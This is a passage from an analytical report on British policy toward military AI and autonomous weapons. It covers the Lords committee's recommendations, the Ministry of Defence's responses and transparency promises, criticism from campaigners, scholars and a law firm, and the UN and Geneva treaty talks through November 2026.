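The ministry's remaining objection is a worry that other governments and campaigners would use British words to argue for a wider ban. They had been free to do so since March 2023, but this did not deter Britain from submitting draft articles under the same title in 2024, with Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland as additional sponsors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024).

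Professor Noam Lubell gave the committee a better reason for doing without a definition, according to a UK Parliament transcript. He preferred basic principles and rules that would apply to any system "regardless of how we define them", because some of the dangers arise earlier in the targeting process, when software identifies objects. Israel's Lavender is a good example of what he meant. But Lubell's approach would need detailed rules for each stage of targeting, and Minto offered only a general principle of human involvement.

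### What became of the promises

Minto said that the ministry would publish its "governance, accountability and reporting mechanisms" that year. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) record that officials told the panel in May that they had recently issued the document internally. The ministry released the public version, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), in November, rather than early in the year as promised in the written reply.

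The document partly answers Lord Lisvane's complaint that the government had given no detail on standards. Teams must test a system across the conditions it is meant for, including realistic extreme cases, and test it again after retraining in case it has lost old abilities. They must record where all training and test data came from. If the ministry cannot get enough assurance about a system, it must not adopt AI for that purpose.

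The ministry did not list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it holds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. The people responsible for the risk judge whether the evidence is good enough, and teams can depart from requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the extra risk. The ministry called the document an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools were unfinished. The public could not read the accompanying guidance, according to Dstl's *Supporting Resources*, a page from the ministry's science laboratory and its partners.

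In the document, the ministry describes an "autonomous system" as one that acts on high-level goals and can choose a course of action "without depending on human oversight and control". Surprisingly, that last phrase also appeared in the definition of fully autonomous weapons that the ministry had withdrawn. In a footnote, the ministry explains that it wanted a comprehensive description "in order to apply the right frameworks to these systems", which is close to the committee's reason for wanting a definition. But the description covers autonomous systems of every kind, and Parliament cannot tell from it which weapons count.

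The ethics panel became more open and then met less often. In August 2023 the ministry was still refusing to publish the panel's minutes, and Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023) could show readers some of its papers only because the group had obtained them under freedom of information law. Minto announced in the debate that the ministry had just published the promised papers, including the minutes of the first six meetings. By then the panel had met again, in January 2024, and the ministry's minutes record that members welcomed the Lords' focus on transparency and urged the ministry to publish as much as it could. In February 2025 the chair said that publication would continue "as a matter of routine", according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025).

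The panel did not meet again until 3 December 2025. In those ten months the government published its Strategic Defence Review and reorganised the Ministry of Defence. By the December meeting, the ministry had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel in future. Members asked for more frequent meetings, and called it a "missed opportunity" that the review had not sufficiently recognised the ministry's responsibility for shaping law and norms on military AI. But they also advised officials, who were preparing to update the 2022 AI policy, to consider the ethical risks of not using AI. Houghton had made a similar point.

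The committee had also wanted a yearly transparency report on the panel's advice. The Ministry of Defence instead published *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a broader account of its work from the officials responsible for AI ethics in each part of defence. Every major defence organisation had appointed one of these officials, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

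Minto said the ministry was still looking for a way to produce fuller spending figures. Cole and Wilkinson noted that the Defence Investment Plan of 2026 allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. That sum covers several years and a different category of equipment, so it cannot show whether AI spending has risen from Minto's £400 million.

Minto did not have time to answer all of Clement-Jones's questions and promised to write to him "in detail". The House therefore heard no answer about Britain's part in the Vienna conference later that month, or about what AI targeting systems meant for international humanitarian law.

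Labour took office in July 2024 and appears to have kept the Conservative position on a definition. The ministry published *Dependable AI* under the new government. In June 2025 an MP asked the armed forces minister, Luke Pollard, whether autonomous weapons were adequately regulated. Like Minto, Pollard relied on existing law. He replied, according to Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that Britain would always comply with the relevant rules and that IHL was "absolutely essential" as the country used more AI-enabled weapons.

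By December 2025, the states meeting in Geneva had provisionally agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). This is close to the description Lisvane's committee had proposed. Nothing in the text is final until the states agree on all of it, but Britain is one of them and could have blocked the wording.

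## Responses from campaigners, scholars, lawyers and the press

Campaigners against autonomous weapons welcomed most of the Lords report in December 2023 and were scathing about the government's reply the following February. They mainly wanted a treaty, and over the next three years they gained far more support for a treaty abroad than from British ministers.

### Campaigners on the report

Drone Wars UK responded to the report on 4 December 2023. It thought the recommendation on human control was the most important, and it welcomed the call for Britain to lead on international rules. It also approved of the committee's scepticism about witnesses' claims that autonomous weapons could be faster and more accurate than existing ones and might limit casualties. The committee had concluded only that the weapons' net effect was difficult to determine.

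Drone Wars UK was more critical of the committee itself. It said the members came "entirely from the core of the UK's political and military establishment" and that some had struggled with the technical concepts. It thought such a panel was "never remotely likely" to oppose new weapons, and it read much of the report as a road map for putting AI into them and winning the public over. But it also thought the members' standing would make their recommendations difficult for ministers to sidestep. Ministers still rejected the recommendations on the definition and on international law.

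The group also credited the committee with an "unequivocal position in support of an international treaty". This overstated the committee's view, because it had said that a non-binding instrument might be enough.

Peter Burt of Drone Wars UK told Computer Weekly that the government was "racing ahead" with autonomous weapons, and that much of what it said in public was "little more than window-dressing". He went further than the committee in wanting Britain to support a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In the same article, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots urged the government to support a treaty.

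These groups overlap. Drone Wars UK belongs to the Stop Killer Robots campaign. Richard Moyes, the managing director of Article 36, was also the campaign's coordinator, according to Article 36's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems*. The groups' agreement therefore reflects one organised position more than several independent judgements of the report.

### "A public relations document"

In Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony*, published on 28 February 2024, Burt called the government's written reply "a public relations document" meant to "sell" existing policy to the media and the public. He thought the ministry had supported the recommendations that suited its plans, such as those on better data and procurement, and rejected those that seriously challenged it. This is broadly right, though the ministry did agree to publish the ethics panel's papers.

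He gave the ministry some credit for accepting that AI weapons need rigorous testing, and might need retesting when they move to a new environment. He also credited it for working on the practical ethics guidance that Drone Wars UK and other groups had long wanted.

Burt was least convinced by the refusal to define autonomous weapons. He took the ministry to mean that a definition would leave Britain "more vulnerable to Russian military action", and asked, "Really?" But he skipped a step in the ministry's argument, which was the fear that a definition would lead to a treaty that restrained Britain and not Russia. That argument is speculative, but it is not as silly as Burt made it sound.

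Burt also accused the ministry of talking to "likeminded nations" and making no effort with the others. This was unfair, since Britain had spent years in the Geneva talks, where Russia takes part. His criticism of consultation at home was better founded, since the ministry said it engaged with "a very wide range of experts" but admitted that it rarely consulted the public. He also noted that the ministry had promised to help hold those who misuse military AI to account in the same document that named Israel as a partner.

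### Elke Schwarz on responsibility and fast approval

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, criticised the reply on different grounds in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*, published after Burt's post. She found some encouraging signs in the reply but thought it hardly dealt with ethics. In her view, a "relatively thin notion of 'responsibility'" had replaced harder ethical questions, especially about AI that helps to choose targets.

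A ministry can show that it is acting responsibly by pointing to its testing, training, legal reviews and chain of command, but even good procedures do not settle whether software should select people to attack at all.

Schwarz also thought the word was politically useful because it separates responsible states, usually Western ones, from irresponsible ones, usually China or Russia. Governments can then dismiss critics who raise ethical problems or ask for evidence that the weapons work. The ministry drew this contrast in its reply, saying that potential adversaries were "unlikely to be as responsible" and that Britain therefore needed "freedom of action". Being more careful than Russia is a low standard, even if the ministry is right about its adversaries.

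Schwarz also expected human involvement to turn into "an accelerated approval process", with officers accepting one target after another "without much scrutiny". She called this kind of involvement "a far cry from meaningful". Armies buy these systems for their speed, and officers lose much of that speed if they check every suggestion thoroughly.

Schwarz was discussing Habsora, the Israeli system that suggests buildings to attack. The reports about Lavender that peers cited in April 2024 fit her argument better, because that system marked individual people. Cole and Wilkinson describe a possible later case from the war in Iran, in which an American strike hit a school. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, allegedly from out-of-date information, and the people overseeing it failed to catch the mistake. Schwarz's argument is less convincing for a ship's defences against missiles,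 where a quick decision may save the crew and there are usually few civilians nearby.

The ministry maintained that accountability stays with people. It said in the reply that it already had "clear lines of accountability" for managing the risks of new technology. The Earl of Minto told the Lords that human involvement would always bring "meaningful human control, responsibility and accountability", Computer Weekly reported. This does not answer Schwarz's question about how much thought anyone gives an attack beforehand, because accountability determines who takes the blame afterwards. The prospect of punishment might make officers more careful, but the ministry did not say how thorough a check had to be.

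### The press and a law firm's reading

UK Defence Journal published most of the committee's press notice on 1 December 2023 without adding comment. Several readers complained that China and other adversaries would ignore such ethical concerns, and Minto made a similar argument in the Lords four months later. Another reader replied that Britain should not respond to immoral weapons by using them itself.

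In an interview with Army Technology about the report, Lord Lisvane said the evidence showed that procurement of AI weapons needed a "complete reset". A fast jet or a frigate can take up to thirty years to go from a stated requirement to deployment, but he thought an AI weapon might take only months. The ministry would therefore need experts on hand to assess bids and have to set conditions for supporting the systems throughout their lives.

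Lisvane also qualified the claim that autonomous weapons would spare civilians. He accepted that they might be more selective and precise, but thought a machine might press home an attack with "more fervour and determination" than pilots "who are worrying about being shot down". However, because a machine has no life to lose, it can also be designed to wait until it has properly identified its target.

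He was confident that the committee's definition would survive "foreseeable change". If somebody developed something "wholly unforeseen", he said, there would have to be an agreed way of amending the definition, which states would also have to negotiate.

Computer Weekly covered the report, the reply and the debate in separate articles. The first two gave critics of the government plenty of space, and the third described the Lords as "split". That was a fair description of the speeches, though peers agreed the motion without a formal vote. The third article also quoted Lord Browne's line that complexity "should not be a refuge but a rebuke", and Lord Stevens's preferred message to the Royal Navy, "continue to proceed with speed".

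Guy Mathews of the law firm DLA Piper discussed the reply in March 2024 on the firm's blog, Technology's Legal Edge. Lord Clement-Jones, who had sat on the committee, contributed to the article, so it was not an independent assessment. In it, he compared the international agreements he wanted with those on nuclear non-proliferation.

Mathews pointed out that the government had refused to adopt a definition "despite conceding that doing so would aid policy making". On nuclear weapons, he wrote that the promise of "human political control" fell short of the ban the committee wanted. He said the promise could be read as allowing a machine to launch nuclear weapons without a human order, as in *Terminator 2*. That reading is strained, because political leaders would hardly be in control of weapons that could launch themselves.

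Mathews also warned that someone outside any army could make an autonomous weapon at home from a consumer drone, a cheap computer and freely available image-recognition software. The committee's main proposals would do little about this, because neither a treaty between states nor a better definition would stop a terrorist. He thought it would need separate controls.

Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government published a news item announcing that the committee had cited one of its researchers, Tsvetelina van Benthem. The school summarised the report's proposals on transparency, parliamentary oversight and public consultation but did not critique them.

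Two articles published in October 2026 raised concerns similar to the committee's. Cole and Wilkinson called for mandatory testing and more openness about how Britain uses military AI. That August, Britain had become the first foreign partner given access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train its systems on battlefield data. This makes the committee's demand for testing standards more pressing, because a system trained on data from one war may perform badly in another. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, an article for the charity Action on Armed Violence, warned that secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors put human control in doubt.

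### The treaty campaign reaches the General Assembly

Before the Lords report came out, campaigners had already been trying to move the talks on autonomous weapons out of Geneva. Article 36 argued in September 2023 that Russia was using the consensus rule there as a veto, which it could not do in the UN General Assembly.

A General Assembly committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in early November, with British support. The resolution called for urgent international action and asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect states' views and report on them, but it did not begin negotiations. Drone Wars UK suggested that pressure from the Lords committee might have influenced the British vote. If so, the pressure must have come from the inquiry's hearings, since the report was not published until a month later.

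The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December 2023. Britain had voted to discuss the problem but did not change its position on a treaty. The UK government's *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* stressed that states committed to peace would need to "embrace the opportunities that AI affords".

The UK government's *Risk mitigation and confidence-building measures*, a 2023 statement to the Geneva talks, had made a better argument against a treaty than Minto's claim that an agreement would be "a gift to our adversaries". It said that a binding instrument could not replace shared good practice, and that rules for complex, fast-changing technology had to suit the particular technology and the way forces used it. But this argument does not rule out a treaty. States could ban a few kinds of weapon by treaty and leave the details of testing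 and use to guidance that they update more often.

### Labour and the Geneva talks

Labour's election victory in July 2024 gave campaigners some hope. John Healey, the new defence secretary, had promised in opposition to "lead moves in the UN" for new arms controls and rules of conflict covering AI. In a briefing for Article 36 that month, *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*, Minor (2024) reminded ministers of this promise and of the Lords committee's call to "lead by example".

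Minor was particularly troubled that the previous government had called a possible treaty "a threat to UK defence interests". She thought such language damaged respect for international law in general. She also pointed out that Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, all NATO allies, supported a binding instrument. Their support weakens the claim that only Britain's adversaries would benefit from one, though they may have judged their own security needs differently.

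Minor urged Britain to negotiate through the General Assembly with whichever states were willing. At a Westminster roundtable in 2025, reported by UNA-UK, one speaker cited as models the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, which willing states negotiated outside the Geneva convention after talks under it had stalled. This approach is weakened by the fact that the states whose weapons cause most concern can stay out. Minor argued that new standards can influence even states that do not join, but she did not show that this would happen with autonomous weapons.

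The prime minister, Keir Starmer, encouraged the campaigners in September 2024, when he told the General Assembly that armies were using AI "without agreed rules" and that Britain would "lead again". A peer then asked whether this meant the government supported a treaty. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, replied in October that Britain would work "constructively and proactively" on the Geneva group's 2023 mandate to draft elements of an instrument. He did not say whether he wanted those elements to become a treaty.

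The Dutch chair of the group turned the elements into a draft called the rolling text. In September 2025, Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that the text was good enough to start negotiations. France, Germany and 12 other NATO members were among them, but Britain was not. Article 36 complained about Britain's absence in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

Article 36 had reason to be annoyed. In May, Britain had helped lead a statement in New York that called the Geneva forum the world's "best opportunity to make progress", but it then declined to support the next step there. Article 36 believed the statement's real purpose was to stop states from discussing the weapons anywhere else. The campaigners had also compromised. The draft required "appropriate human judgement and control" but did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and Article 36 considers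 such a ban critical for protecting civilians.

Britain repeated its position that November. The UK government (2025) told the convention's annual meeting that the group's discussions had been "constructive and detailed", while 44 other states submitted a paper calling for negotiations. Asked in Parliament whether Britain supported treaty talks in 2027, the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty again cited the group's mandate and argued that conclusions reached by consensus would have "the most meaningful impact". His argument has some merit, because rules that Russia and the United States accept would cover far more of the weapons, but it assumes that the two countries will eventually accept some.

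### Two more years of talks

Support for negotiations grew quickly in 2026. By 4 September, 76 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 70 parties to the convention, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Those 70 are more than half of the convention's 128 parties. But the group's final report was "significantly watered down", according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), though states could still agree at the review conference in November to negotiate.

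In Britain, Andy Bailey opened a parliamentary petition, *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons*, on 16 October. By 4 November it had 212 signatures, far short of the 10,000 needed for a government response. The number may be low because few people had heard of the petition, so it cannot replace the research into public attitudes that the Lords committee wanted.

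The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The executive director of Stop Killer Robots said that only about a dozen states, including the United States, Israel and Russia, opposed a binding instrument (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The campaign put the number of supporters at 130, a total that includes every state that has expressed general support at any time since its researchers began counting. Halfway through the conference, the campaign gave a lower figure of 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

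Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to limit machines that kill without human control, but their proposal failed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, the parties gave themselves two more years to work on an instrument. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that any rules they produce could be binding or optional.

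Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said states were "pushing the can down the road".

Britain was not one of the seven states that proposed negotiations. Like every other party at the conference, it accepted the compromise, which was close to its ministers' position. Since 2023 they had supported working on an instrument without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The parties now have until 2028 to decide that.
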